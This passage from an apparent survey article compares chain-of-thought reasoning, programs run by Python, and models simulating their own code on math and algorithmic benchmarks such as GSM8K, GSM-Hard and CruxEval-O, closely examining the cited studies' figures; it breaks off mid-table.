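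FinQA shows the opposite pattern. A bare equation still beats chain of thought by 18.5 points, so more than three quarters of the gain from programs remains without the steps and names. The financial questions involve large numbers, and a fairly short calculation usually seems to be enough, so exact arithmetic helps more here and layout less.

SVAMP fits neither pattern neatly. An equation with Python beats chain of thought by 5.5 points on this benchmark, although there was very little arithmetic for the calculator to correct. Different prompt examples may explain the gap, since Chen and colleagues chose theirs for each benchmark and took the chain-of-thought score from earlier work.

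Gao and colleagues describe their one-line result as a fall to the level of direct answers, but Codex scored only 19.7% with direct answers, 28.1 points lower. The model doesn't write out its steps in either case. The main difference is that Python evaluates the one-line expression, while the network has to produce a direct answer itself. An interpreter evidently helps a lot when the model can't write out its steps, and less when it has already written them.

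Cheng and colleagues found that written steps help mainly with computing and only a little with finding the right expression. The poor score for one-line programs seems to conflict with this, because Codex gained 24.2 points from writing its programs in steps even though Python did the computing. The newer models that Cheng and colleagues tested may be better at finding an expression without writing out steps.

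Another test by Wei and colleagues shows that the benefit of writing an equation first depends on how many steps a question takes. They had LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, write only an equation before answering, with no tool. The model scored 35.1% on SVAMP this way, close to the 36.7% for chain of thought and above the 29.5% for direct answers. On GSM8K, where questions take more steps, it scored 5.4%, no better than the 6.5% for direct answers and well below the 14.3% for chain of thought.

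One of the wrong answers also shows how hard it can be to sort errors into types. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20, and the question asks for his total. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. That is a reasoning error, because it took 25% of the minutes instead of 25% more than the points. But it is also an arithmetic error, because 4 + 20 × 0.25 is 9. Mike's total is also 9, so a calculator would have given the correct answer despite the faulty reasoning, and the improvement would have counted as arithmetic offloading.

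### Taking Python away

Gao and colleagues also tested in-model execution, in which the language model itself predicts the program's output and no interpreter is used. Codex scored 23.2% on GSM8K this way, against 72.0% when Python ran the programs. Gao and colleagues conclude that models can be excellent at planning solutions but are "still incapable of executing them".

The prompt doesn't support a conclusion that strong. In each example, the final answer came straight after the code. The toy program ended by returning `result`, and the next line was `ans = 9`. The program contained lines like `total_received = mom_toys + dad_toys`, but it didn't show that `total_received` was 4. Codex had to work through every line in the forward passes that produced the final number, without writing down any intermediate values.

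This is close to a direct answer with the plan already on the page. Having the plan there raised the score by just 3.5 points over an ordinary direct answer. Even with the operations chosen and in the right order, the model usually couldn't carry them out without writing down intermediate results. Comparing this setup with chain of thought is unfair, though, because chain of thought lets the model write that 93 + 39 is 132 and then use the 132. Codex got 65.6% that way, so it could evidently execute most grade-school plans when it could write down the results of each step.

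With these numbers, the two ways of dividing the gap look like this:

| Approach, for Codex on GSM8K | Structure | Arithmetic | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a calculator to chain of thought | +6.2 | +2.3 | 8.5 |
| Have the model run its own program, then add Python | −42.4 | +48.8 | 6.4 |

The totals differ slightly because the scores for chain of thought and programs differ between the two papers. The much larger difference in the parts comes mostly from the missing intermediate values. The model writes these out in chain of thought but not in this kind of program, and Python then makes up for the loss. Codex can do most of the work behind the interpreter's nearly 50 points unaided in chain of thought, although the bottom row alone might suggest that it could never do that work.

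A better test would let the model write down each variable's value as it steps through the program. Later experiments, including those on the Chain of Code and MathCoder systems, have looked more closely at models running their own programs.

### The same program, run by the model and by Python

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, gave models more room to reason and compared three ways of solving a problem. In the first, the model reasoned in ordinary language and was told not to use code. In the second, in-model execution, it wrote a Python program, reasoned in words about what the program would do, and gave an answer, all in one response. In the third, outside execution, the researchers ran the program from that same response in Python. The last two scores come from identical programs, so a difference between them can't be due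 to program quality.

The 40 tasks included arithmetic, sorting, searching text, finding routes through networks, geometry and optimization. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct and Codestral-2508 each attempted all 1,113 problems three times. The six models got 17.21% right when they reasoned in ordinary language, 17.37% when they simulated running their own code, and 48.84% when Python ran it.

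The difference between language and in-model execution was 0.15 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.61. On average, writing code made almost no difference when the model still had to execute it. Individual models differed slightly in both directions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring 1.2 points lower with code and Codestral 0.8 points higher. Running the code in Python added another 31.47 points, and this method stayed well ahead as the problems got harder and the other two methods declined.

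Tong and colleagues use a formula to show where that gain comes from. If G is the share of programs that give the right answer when Python runs them, the error rate with Python is 1 − G.

The model can go wrong in two ways. It may fail to work out the output of a good program, which happens with probability e. Or the program may be bad and the model may get the wrong answer too. If r is the chance that it somehow gets the right answer despite a bad program, then

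model's error rate = G × e + (1 − G) × (1 − r)

Subtracting Python's error rate leaves

Python's advantage = G × e − (1 − G) × r

The first term is the share of all cases in which Python succeeds and the model fails. Tong and colleagues call these execution wins, and they made up 33.08% of cases. The second term covers recoveries, where the model succeeds and Python fails, and these made up 1.61%. The difference is 31.47 points, exactly the gap between the two scores. This match follows from arithmetic and holds for any model on any task, so the important result is how much larger the first term is than the second.

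They also show how often the models failed on good programs. Python got 48.84% of cases right, so that is the share of good programs, and

e = 33.08 ÷ 48.84 ≈ 68%

When the models had written a program that would have given the right answer, they still got the answer wrong about two thirds of the time. When the program was bad, they answered correctly in only about 3% of cases (1.61 ÷ 51.16). Even these results may overstate how well the models used their programs, since a model can ignore its program and solve the question another way.

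This is much stronger evidence of a failure to execute than the 23.2% for Codex, because the models could write out their reasoning before they answered. It still doesn't prove that they couldn't follow the programs. A model that reaches a loop with hundreds of repetitions may summarize it or guess, even if it could have traced every repetition.

Tong and colleagues add a theoretical argument that code is never worse than language as a way of writing down a solution. They treat a solution as a core that determines the answer, plus irrelevant details such as variable names and phrasing. Language, they assume, has all the irrelevant variation of code and then some more. For a simple linear predictor that gives these details weights v, the error with code minus the error with language is

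vᵀ(Σ_code − Σ_language)v ≤ 0

where each Σ measures how much the irrelevant details vary. Since language varies more, code can't do worse. But the conclusion mostly restates the assumption. If the sentences contain something useful that the program lacks, the proof no longer applies, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

Their follow-up experiment suggests that this may happen. They translated programs into ordinary language, added the translations to the questions, and compared them with solutions that the models had written in language from the start. Overall they found no significant difference. In a more detailed test of Claude Haiku 4.5, however, the translations always did worse, by 4.5 to 13.3 points depending on how many examples the translating model had seen, possibly because a solution in words includes results as well as operations, while a description of a program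 gives only the operations.

### What Python was doing in the algorithmic tasks

"Arithmetic offloading" is too narrow a name for most of Python's contribution here. The gain varied a lot by type of task:

| Type of task | Problems | Language | Code run by model | Code run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic | 180 | 46.2 | 47.3 | 86.2 |
| Binary search | 35 | 22.4 | 28.6 | 32.9 |
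| Selecting items, matching text | 135 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Tasks whose steps grow with the square of the input | 297 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 38.9 |
| Scheduling, convex hulls and some others | 106 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NP-hard optimization | 360 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |

Nobody knows an always-fast method for solving NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. Solving one exactly can mean searching a huge number of possibilities. If we weight each gain by the number of problems, these tasks account for about 54% of Python's total advantage, and basic arithmetic accounts for about 20%.

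Python also had access to libraries, including PuLP, which solves optimization problems. A program can state the constraints and call PuLP without specifying how to solve the problem. A model predicting that program's output would have to devise a method and carry it out. So some of the execution wins may come from an algorithm that the model never wrote, much as SymPy gave Codex a way to solve equations.

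The row of zeros covers ten tasks, some involving sorting, for which no program from any of the six models gave a correct answer. Sorting a list takes a single command in Python, so it is hard to believe the models couldn't program it. It seems more likely that the scoring didn't accept what the question asked for. The zeros lower all three average scores, but they don't affect the two-thirds figure, which depends only on programs that worked.

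Just over half of all the programs failed, and an interpreter can't do much about that. Excluding cases where only the output format was wrong, about 70% of the failures were programs that Python ran as written but that gave a wrong answer because the program itself was wrong. Another 12% crashed, 9% contained invalid code and 9% timed out. The mix varied by model, with crashes making up nearly a third of Mixtral's failures and timeouts nearly a third of Haiku's.

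### Stronger models

Tong and colleagues also tested two more capable models on a subset of 350 problems. The brackets show the number of correct answers and the number of responses counted.

| Model | Language | Code run by model | Code run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 (149 of 350) | 41.4 (145 of 350) | 54.0 (175 of 324) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7 (174 of 330) | 73.4 (116 of 158) | 77.5 (107 of 138) |

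GPT-5.4 scored 12.6 points higher when Python ran its programs than when the model executed them itself, compared with a gap of 31.5 points for the six main models. GPT-5.4's gap falls to 8.6 points if the 26 uncounted programs are all counted as wrong. GPT-5.4 was no better at executing its own code than at reasoning in language, but it was far better at both than the weaker models were on the full set.

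Claude Opus 4.6 scores more than 20 points higher when it writes code and runs it itself, which would suggest a large structural benefit, but that score covers fewer than half of the problems. If every missing response counts as wrong, the three scores become 49.7%, 33.1% and 30.6%, and the order reverses. The responses may be missing for reasons unrelated to difficulty, or they may be missing mostly on the hard problems. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether code helped Opus at all.

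The gap also narrows for some models trained specifically for coding. On a quarter of the data, Grok Code Fast 1 scored 47.7% both when reasoning in language and when executing its own code itself, and 56.0% when Python ran the code. Qwen3-Coder still had a wide gap, scoring 26.9% when it executed the code itself and 56.2% with Python. The two models wrote working programs about equally often, but Grok was much better at working out what its programs would do. Failures to execute programs in this study therefore depend partly on the particular model, and training can evidently reduce them.

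### Why word problems and algorithms give different answers

On GSM8K, layout seems to matter more than exact arithmetic. On the algorithmic tasks, layout adds almost nothing, while execution adds over 30 points. These results are compatible because the two sets of questions are difficult in different ways.

A grade-school word problem has only a few calculations, mostly with small numbers. The hard part is deciding what to calculate and keeping track of what each number means. Descriptive variable names and separate steps help with both. A model that has written out its steps in words can usually do the arithmetic, so Python has few errors to correct.

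The algorithmic tasks often call for a standard method that the model has seen many times in code, so writing it in Python rather than English doesn't improve the plan much. The remaining difficulty is carrying out a long series of exact operations, where one mistake can ruin the answer. FinQA falls somewhere in between, with large numbers but fairly short calculations, and most of the gain there remains when the model writes only an equation.

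The structural benefit also depends on what runs the program. Descriptive names helped Codex by 12.8 points when Python did the arithmetic, because a better plan led directly to a better answer. If the model has to execute the plan itself, a better plan may not improve the answer. Tong and colleagues measured what code adds when the model does all the work, and their models failed so often that an improvement in planning would have been hard to see. Their 0.15 points therefore don't contradict the earlier finding that layout matters.

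## Language models running their own programs without an interpreter

A language model that executes a program itself can give the output immediately or first write down how each line changes the variables. Codex had to answer immediately when it scored 23.2% in Gao and colleagues' test. Other experiments have compared the two methods, and some have trained models to execute programs better.

### One loop, run two ways

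Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, tested models on short programs like this one:

```
def grow(total):
    rounds = 2
    while rounds > 0:
        total = total * 2
        rounds = rounds - 1
    return total

output = grow(6)
```

The function starts with 6 in `total` and doubles it each time around the loop, until the counter `rounds` reaches 0. A model that answers immediately must work out that the loop runs twice and that doubling 6 twice gives 24, all within the forward passes that produce the digits of the answer and without writing down the intermediate value, 12.

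The alternative is to write a trace, which lists each line as the program reaches it, together with the values of the variables:

| Line | `total` afterward | `rounds` afterward |
|---|---|---|
| `rounds = 2` | 6 | 2 |
| `while rounds > 0` (true) | 6 | 2 |
| `total = total * 2` | 12 | 2 |
| `rounds = rounds - 1` | 12 | 1 |
| `while rounds > 0` (true) | 12 | 1 |
| `total = total * 2` | 24 | 1 |
| `rounds = rounds - 1` | 24 | 0 |
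| `while rounds > 0` (false) | 24 | 0 |
| `return total` | 24 | |

The model needs only the row above and one line of code to write each row, and the hardest calculation is 12 × 2. But the trace gets longer with every pass through the loop. If `rounds` started at 200 instead of 2, the table would have 603 rows.

This function always returns four times its input, so a model can also get 24 with a single multiplication, without following the loop. A correct output therefore doesn't prove that the model ran the program.

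### Scratchpads

Nye and colleagues called the space for this kind of written working a scratchpad. They argued that transformers were bad at executing code partly because they had to do it in one forward pass. Besides giving the model more passes, a scratchpad may stop small errors from building up, since the model can still write exactly "12" when its internal value is slightly off.

A model with 137 billion parameters was tested on 200 programs made of small integers, simple loops and conditions. With three examples in the prompt, it got 11% right when it answered immediately and 26.5% when it wrote traces. After further training on similar programs, the scores rose to 20% and 41.5%. The 26.5% depends on lenient scoring, because the last line of the model's traces used the variable's name from inside the function instead of `output`. Under the original scoring rule, the model would have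 scored roughly zero.

A model needs training to write traces well. Nye and colleagues also tested their model on real Python problems, counting a problem as solved only if the model predicted the right output for all three test inputs. After training on 374 problems, the model solved 5.1% with traces and 10.3% when it answered directly. They then had the model write about 17,000 more programs, ran them in Python, and trained it on the results. This raised the score with traces to 17.3%, but the score for answering directly fell to 5.1%. Still more data raised the score with traces to 26.6%. These figures cover only the 212 of 500 problems whose traces fit within 512 tokens.

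The scratchpad's benefit could have come from more detailed training rather than from writing out the steps. To test this, Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers with written steps, then retrained them to answer directly. These models did no better than models trained without the steps. Bai and colleagues, however, got a network to multiply directly by training it with written steps and gradually removing them.

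A scratchpad also preserves mistakes. If the model writes 13 instead of 12 in the table above, it will probably double that to get 26. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that scratchpads store values without checking that each follows from the last, and that they become harder to use reliably as they grow.

### How much the stored values help

In *Chain of Code*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) compared both kinds of in-model execution with Python on GSM8K. They used text-davinci-003, one of the older OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested.

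| Method | Score on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16 |
| Program, with the model predicting the output at once | 22 |
| Program, with the model writing the variables' values | 45 |
| Chain of thought | 63 |
| Program run by Python | 71 |

When the model writes a program and predicts its output at once, it scores only 6 points higher than when it answers directly, so writing the program helps little by itself. Writing out the intermediate values adds another 23 points, although the model still does all the calculation. That is nearly half of the 49-point difference between predicting the output at once and running the program in Python, so much of the model's apparent inability to execute programs came from not writing down the intermediate values.

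The model still made many mistakes with notes. Running the programs in Python gave the right answer on 71% of the questions, compared with 45% when the model ran them itself. The model must therefore have failed on at least 26 of every 71 programs that gave the right answer in Python, or more than a third.

The 45% is also well below the 63% for chain of thought, although the model writes down intermediate values in both cases. One reason may be that a program's variables don't record every step. In an illustration in *Chain of Code*, Roger has 5 balls and buys 2 packs of 3. The solution in words has two steps, 2 packs of 3 balls is 6 balls, and then 5 + 6 = 11. The program does both calculations in one line, `num_balls += 2 * 3`, so the network has to get from 5 to 11 without writing down the 6.

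With chain of thought, the model can also choose each calculation based on earlier results, while a program fixes the whole plan in advance. About 29% of the programs failed even when Python ran them, and simulating a bad program perfectly reproduces its wrong answer. Training data probably also contains far more solutions in words than lists of variable values. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these factors contributes.

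Results from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 difficult tasks, suggest that the size of the steps matters. These are five of the tasks:

| Task | Output at once | Values written | Chain of thought | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking Shuffled Objects | 24 | 71 | 72 | 96 |
| Web of Lies | 50 | 96 | 100 | 97 |
| Object Counting | 50 | 57 | 82 | 98 |
| Word Sorting | 54 | 54 | 50 | 100 |
| Multi-Step Arithmetic | 1 | 0 | 48 | 100 |

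In Tracking Shuffled Objects, people swap things and the model has to say who ends up with what. Each swap is a small update, and writing the values brings the score almost level with chain of thought. Writing the values doesn't help with Multi-Step Arithmetic, which has questions such as ((−3 + 5 × 8 × −4) − (9 − 8 × −7)). Python can evaluate that in one line, so there may be no intermediate variables to write down, whereas in words the model can work through the brackets one at a time. Writing the values also doesn't help with sorting words, which is a single command in Python.

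One clear advantage of in-model execution is that it can handle lines Python can't run. Li and colleagues let the model write functions such as `is_fruit(object)` without defining them. Python ran the lines it could, and the model supplied the results of the rest. This combination scored 84% across the 23 tasks, compared with 63% when the model ran every line and wrote out the values, and 48% for Python alone.

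### Predicted results against real ones

Researchers can test execution directly by keeping the model the same and changing only where the program's output comes from. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2023) did this with CodeLlama-34B in *MathCoder*. They trained it on 80,000 math solutions that alternate between words, code and the code's output, and it learned to predict the outputs too. In testing, either the model wrote each output itself or Python supplied it, and the model then continued its solution.

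| Benchmark | Output predicted by the model | Output from Python | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.1 | 79.9 | 25.8 |
| MATH | 16.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 |
| SVAMP | 69.6 | 81.9 | 12.3 |
| Mathematics | 20.6 | 74.2 | 53.6 |
| SimulEq | 14.2 | 63.6 | 49.4 |
| Average | 35.1 | 69.1 | 34.0 |

In this format the output comes immediately after the code, with no room for a trace. One example asks how much money some friends had before a road trip. The code states an equation and calls SymPy's `solve` function, and the output is 340. Without Python, the model would have to write 340 right after the call, solving the equation with no written steps. That probably helps explain the large difference on SimulEq, a set of algebra word problems.

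The 34-point average therefore overstates the network's limits without tools. The model could reason in words between blocks of code, but it was trained to leave the hard calculations to the code. A model trained to work through the algebra in words might have needed Python much less.

Learning to predict the outputs didn't make the model better at solving problems with Python, either. Wang and colleagues trained another version without output prediction, and it averaged 70.2% with Python, 1.1 points higher. They suggest the simpler training task let the model concentrate on the math, though the difference is small.

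### Where simulation breaks down

*Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues, 2025) tested different parts of programming separately. The models had no interpreter but could write out their working.

The simplest programs were straight-line code, which has no loops or branches. Llama-2-70B and CodeLlama-34B struggled with programs of just 10 instructions. GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B reliably handled longer programs that mixed addition, subtraction and copying values. Most errors came when a model skipped the trace and gave only a final result. Logical "and" and "or" instructions were hard for every model, perhaps because they are rare in training data.

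Longer programs can reduce accuracy even when the extra instructions don't affect the answer. In another test, the answer depended on a chain of only five instructions, whatever else the program contained. GPT-4o did well on short programs, but its accuracy fell to zero as they grew toward 50 lines. The models often stopped partway through, skipped an update or made a mistake with a negative sign. They also used old values of variables that the program had since reset to zero. These are mostly bookkeeping errors, which exact arithmetic alone wouldn't prevent.

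Nested loops are harder because they let a short program take a very large number of steps. If each loop repeats five times, three nested loops run the innermost code 125 times, and nine run it almost 2 million times. La Malfa and colleagues kept the results between −1024 and 1024 so that large numbers wouldn't cause the errors. Accuracy dropped most sharply beyond two levels of nesting.

GPT-4 did better than Llama-3-70B on these programs, although Llama-3-70B was better at straight-line code. GPT-4 also wrote fewer tokens when the loops were deeply nested. Despite its higher score, it appeared to guess the result from a pattern in the code, while Llama-3-70B tried to go through the instructions one by one.

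Models took a similar shortcut when sorting. La Malfa and colleagues gave models eight sorting algorithms and lists of up to 40 numbers. GPT-3.5-Turbo often got the right result for well-known algorithms, but with less common ones it tried to trace the code and failed even on short lists. On the longest lists it wrote much less and was accurate again, apparently because it had stopped following the algorithm and just written the numbers in order. The typical error with this shortcut is dropping repeated numbers. In one case, 58 appeared four times in the list but three times in the output.

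La Malfa and colleagues paired classic functions with slight variations to see when models recall a familiar algorithm instead of reading the code. They removed the functions' names so that the models couldn't recognize them by name. One pair was the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, and the Padovan sequence, which skips the previous number and adds the two before that. Their code looks similar, but with an input of 10 the Fibonacci function returns 55 and the Padovan function returns 12. GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B were accurate on the classic functions and much less accurate on the variations. Explicitly telling the models to simulate every instruction helped only slightly.

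A benchmark full of standard algorithms can therefore make a model look better at execution than it is. The variations are a fairer test because they are about as long as the standard algorithms and take about as many steps.

### Training on execution traces

Models see a lot of code in training, but most of it doesn't show what happens when the code runs. In *CWM* (2025), Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team ran Python programs, including more than 120 million functions, and recorded the local variables after each line. They then trained a 32-billion-parameter model, Code World Model, to predict these records along with other data.

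Adding traces to the training data of smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, raised the score on CruxEval-O from 44.6% to 73.9%. In this benchmark, a model predicts what a short Python function returns. Some of the gain could come from the model trained on traces writing one out before it answered. The finished 32-billion-parameter model, which could reason in writing, scored 94.3%.

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) used ordinary language instead. They had a model turn recorded traces into step-by-step explanations and discarded any that ended with the wrong output. They then trained Qwen2.5 models with and without these explanations, keeping the amount of training equal. Adding the explanations raised CruxEval-O scores from 37.5% to 68.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 48.5% to 75.5% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

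The skill didn't transfer to every other task. The 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell from 84.2% to 82.6%, and the smaller model's also fell slightly. In Meta's tests, adding traces barely changed the score for fixing real software bugs, which was 18.4% with traces and 18.6% without. Poor execution evidently wasn't the main thing that limited these models on word problems or bug fixing.

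Programs from coding competitions are harder to simulate than the short functions in CruxEval-O. For the competition programs, Maimon and colleagues added reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the correct output and −1 otherwise. The table shows Code World Model's results on two sets of these programs. Both versions of the model had already trained on the explanations and could write out their reasoning.

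| | First set, one attempt | First set, any of ten attempts | Second set, one attempt | Second set, any of ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3 | 62.1 | 38.4 | 73.5 |
| After reinforcement learning | 89.6 | 94.2 | 89.2 | 94.0 |

Models can also learn to simulate programs they wrote themselves. After training on both writing and simulating programs, Code World Model correctly predicted the outputs of its own solutions 80.2% of the time on one set of competition problems and 86.5% on another. Meta's released version scored 57.7% and 68.6%.

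In one practical test, the model's simulation worked nearly as well as real execution. The model wrote a program, simulated it on the example inputs in the question, and revised it if the predicted outputs were wrong. It solved 63.2% and 62.3% of the problems in the two sets, compared with 65.3% and 63.8% when it was given real outputs. Maimon and colleagues also tried the procedure with the released Code World Model and Qwen3-32B, neither of which had this extra training. Both solved fewer problems on their first full attempt than they did without the procedure, and they often mispredicted the outputs and did not use the feedback.

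### What the improvement implies

Qwen2.5-7B had the same number of layers whether or not its training included the explanations, so an architectural limit can't explain the failures that the training removed. The model hadn't learned to do something that its design allowed. The same may be true of many failures in earlier studies, including some that Tong and colleagues found when models ran their own good programs.

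Reinforcement learning also seems to have made Code World Model more reliable. Before that training, the model was right on only 30.3% of single attempts on the first set, but it answered 62.1% of the questions correctly at least once in ten attempts. Some of those successes may have been lucky guesses, because competition programs sometimes print only "YES" or "NO".

These results mostly concern models that write out their steps as they execute a program, so they don't show that a single forward pass can do the same. They also leave very long runs largely untested. Both groups excluded traces with more than 10,000 recorded events from their training data, and the plain-language explanations could summarize a repetitive loop instead of stepping through each iteration. Training may have made the models better at summarizing loops in this way as well as at following each line.

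Maimon and colleagues name large multiplications and logarithms as the main remaining weakness. This may be partly because of how they recorded the programs. Python multiplies two large numbers in a single line, so a trace contains the numbers and their product but none of the steps in between. The network has to do the whole calculation between one written value and the next, as it does with Roger's 2 packs of 3, but this calculation is much harder.

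## What larger and altered numbers show

When a model gets a word problem wrong, the score alone doesn't show whether it chose the wrong operations or miscalculated. One way to find out is to keep the story and the operations and make the numbers bigger. Olivia's bagels take one multiplication and one subtraction whether she starts with $23 or $15,687. If a model solves the first version and fails the second, arithmetic is the obvious suspect:

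extra calculation slips ≈ accuracy with small numbers − accuracy with large numbers

A drop in accuracy on larger numbers can be blamed on a model's arithmetic only if the numbers don't change how the model plans its solution, the altered question still makes sense, and the recorded answer is correct. Having the model write programs partly checks this, because Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as single digits. If the model also does worse with programs, something besides its arithmetic has gone wrong.

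### GSM-Hard

About half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so it is a gentle test of arithmetic. Gao and colleagues built a harder version, GSM-Hard, by replacing one number in each test question with a random integer of up to seven digits. These are the results for Codex, in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7 | 5.0 | −14.7 |
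| Chain of thought | 65.6 | 23.1 | −42.5 |
| Program run by Python (PAL) | 72.0 | 61.2 | −10.8 |

Program-aided reasoning's lead over chain of thought grew from 6.4 points to 38.1. The worked examples in the chain-of-thought prompt had small numbers, which might have disadvantaged the model, so Gao and colleagues also tried examples with numbers as large as those in the questions. The chain-of-thought score rose only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

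They then compared what Codex wrote for 25 questions, each with a small number in one version and a large number in the other. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 of the pairs, and they concluded that the main problem was arithmetic.

In one original question, a bag marked $140 has a 5% discount, and Codex wrote that the buyer pays 95% of the price, which is $133. The altered question changes the price to $3,921,772.0722. Codex wrote the same sentences but gave 95% of the price as $3,730,654.0682. The correct answer is $3,725,683.4686, so Codex was about $4,971 too high, an error of about 0.13%. It chose the right operation both times, so the error was in the arithmetic.

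Gao and colleagues published five of the 25 pairs, and the other four are less tidy:

| Question | New number | What happened with the new number |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a bag after a discount | 3,921,772.0722 | Right plan, wrong multiplication |
| Cost of 200 pounds of onions | 409,201 per pound | Right plan, right answer |
| Cost of a pair of contact lenses | 5,451,440 per box | Wrong plan, wrong division |
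| Cost of green and red food baskets | 9,412,763 per green basket | Wrong plan, wrong multiplication |
| Number of yellow bumper cars | 9,318,738 red cars | Same plan, wrong subtraction, impossible question |

The onion answer is correct, so the sample wasn't limited to failures. Multiplying by 200 is easy even when the other number has six digits.

Codex got the contact lens question wrong even with the small number. Two boxes at $100 each, less 10%, cost $180 and hold 90 pairs, so a pair costs $2. Codex left out the discount and divided by 180 lenses instead of 90 pairs, which gave $1.11. With the large number, it applied the discount but counted the cost of only one box. Gao and colleagues still classed the two texts as identical, which suggests their standard was fairly lenient.

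In the basket question, Codex made a reasoning error when the question used a large number. The buyer gets $2 off each of three red baskets, and with small numbers Codex correctly took off $6. With the large number, it took off 18 × 2 = $36, although the discount had not changed.

With only 25 pairs, the true share of near-identical texts could be from about 45% to 80%. The comparison supports the view that arithmetic was a large part of the problem, but it can't show how large.

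### Impossible questions and recycled answers

The bumper-car question shows a weakness in the benchmark. The rink has 75 cars in total, but after the change 9,318,738 of them are red. Following the original steps gives −46,593,607 yellow cars. Codex miscalculated and wrote −55,828,829, but it is odd to grade a model on a question whose correct answer is a negative number of cars.

*MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a GSM-Hard question whose official solution is a negative number of cups. Their model, which mixes ordinary language with code, identified this as nonsensical. Another tool-using model, ToRA, got the negative number from its program and then dropped the minus sign when it wrote the answer. Liao and colleagues argue that common sense can be lost in this way when solutions are written mostly in code.

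A model can gain the mark for an impossible question by calculating an answer anyway, but it loses the mark if it points out the problem. Most models seem to calculate an answer. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four models on questions with impossible premises, based on 100 GSM8K problems. All four, including OpenAI's o4-mini, tended to work out an answer instead of pointing out the problem. So impossible questions may have lowered Codex's score less than one might expect, though they could lower a more careful model's score considerably.

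The stored answers to the altered questions are another concern, because most of them came from PAL. PAL's programs had answered 71% of the original GSM8K questions correctly. For each of these, Gao and colleagues put the new number into the program and stored the result. For the remaining questions, they sampled more programs, up to 100 times, until one gave the right GSM8K answer. They worked out the last 50 by hand.

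A program can reach the right answer by luck, though. LaMDA's expression 4 + 20 × 0.25 gave the correct total of 9 for Mike's ping-pong points. If the 4 became 4,000,000, the same expression would give 4,000,005, but the correct total would be 9,000,000, which is 4,000,000 points plus the 5,000,000 he gets by scoring 25% more the second time. Gao and colleagues knew about this risk and checked 25 programs by hand, finding no errors. Faulty programs are therefore probably uncommon, but 25 is too few to rule out an error rate of several percent.

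GSM-Hard can also inherit mistakes from GSM8K. *KisMATH* (2025) reports in its appendix that 11 of 1,000 GSM8K test questions had wrong answers and 9 were ambiguous. The check covered only questions where OpenAI's o3 disagreed with the official answer, so it could have missed others. Vendrow and colleagues found a larger share of badly posed questions in their sample.

### Why PAL lost ground too

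PAL fell by 10.8 points on GSM-Hard, even though Python did its arithmetic. Errors in the benchmark's stored answers don't explain this drop well. For the 71% of questions that PAL had solved, the stored answer came from PAL's own program with the new number in it. If Codex had written the same program for the altered question, its answer would have matched the stored one, even if both were wrong, and PAL would have stayed near 72%.

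Codex scored 61.2% on the questions with larger numbers, so for at least one question in ten it must have written a program that worked differently from its program for the original version. Some of this could be ordinary variation, since Gao and colleagues ran each test with three orderings of the examples in the prompt, but the average GSM8K score hardly changed between orderings. More likely, an unusual number, or the unusual situation it created, affected how the model planned its solution.

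*Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar results. It tested models on GSM8K questions with increasingly large numbers and counted logical and arithmetic errors separately. Arithmetic errors rose steadily as the numbers grew, and logical errors often rose too. Solutions with both kinds of error were counted only as logical errors, so the arithmetic count is too low.

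A rough correction for GSM-Hard is to subtract PAL's loss from the loss with chain of thought:

42.5 − 10.8 = 31.7 points

This assumes that large numbers disrupt plans in words and plans in code equally, which nobody has shown. The reference answers also favor PAL, so its real loss may be greater. Still, only a very large adjustment would make the arithmetic effect disappear.

GSM-Hard shows that Codex often couldn't multiply or subtract seven-digit numbers in a single written step. In the published examples, it wrote each calculation as one equation without working through it digit by digit. A model that wrote out the long multiplication might have scored higher.

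### Separating longer numbers from longer problems

GSM-Hard changes one number but not the length of the problem. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Liu and Ran, 2026) varies both number size and problem length. Its benchmark, GSM-AB, has 2,000 word problems, with 100 for each combination of three to six digits per number and two to six operations.

They began with arithmetic expressions that add, subtract and multiply six-digit numbers. Then they changed only the numbers, replacing them with shorter ones, so a three-digit question has the same operations in the same order as its six-digit counterpart. They computed the answers directly from the expressions and chose the numbers so that no subtraction gave a negative result. This avoids GSM-Hard's recycled answers and negative numbers of cars.

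A language model turned the expressions into stories. Liu and Ran kept a story only if it used exactly the right numbers and a language model could solve it correctly by writing out the steps. The wording still differs between the three-digit and six-digit versions, because six-digit quantities need a setting such as a warehouse or a website instead of a kitchen. Stories with more operations are also more elaborate, and a different model wrote some of them.

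The results for two models show how much the size of the numbers matters. The models either reasoned in words or wrote code for a computer to run, using Lean, a programming language best known for checking mathematical proofs. Each score is the number of correct answers out of 100.

| Model and method | 3 digits, 2 operations | 3 digits, 6 operations | 6 digits, 2 operations | 6 digits, 6 operations |
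|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, words | 99 | 87 | 73 | 21 |
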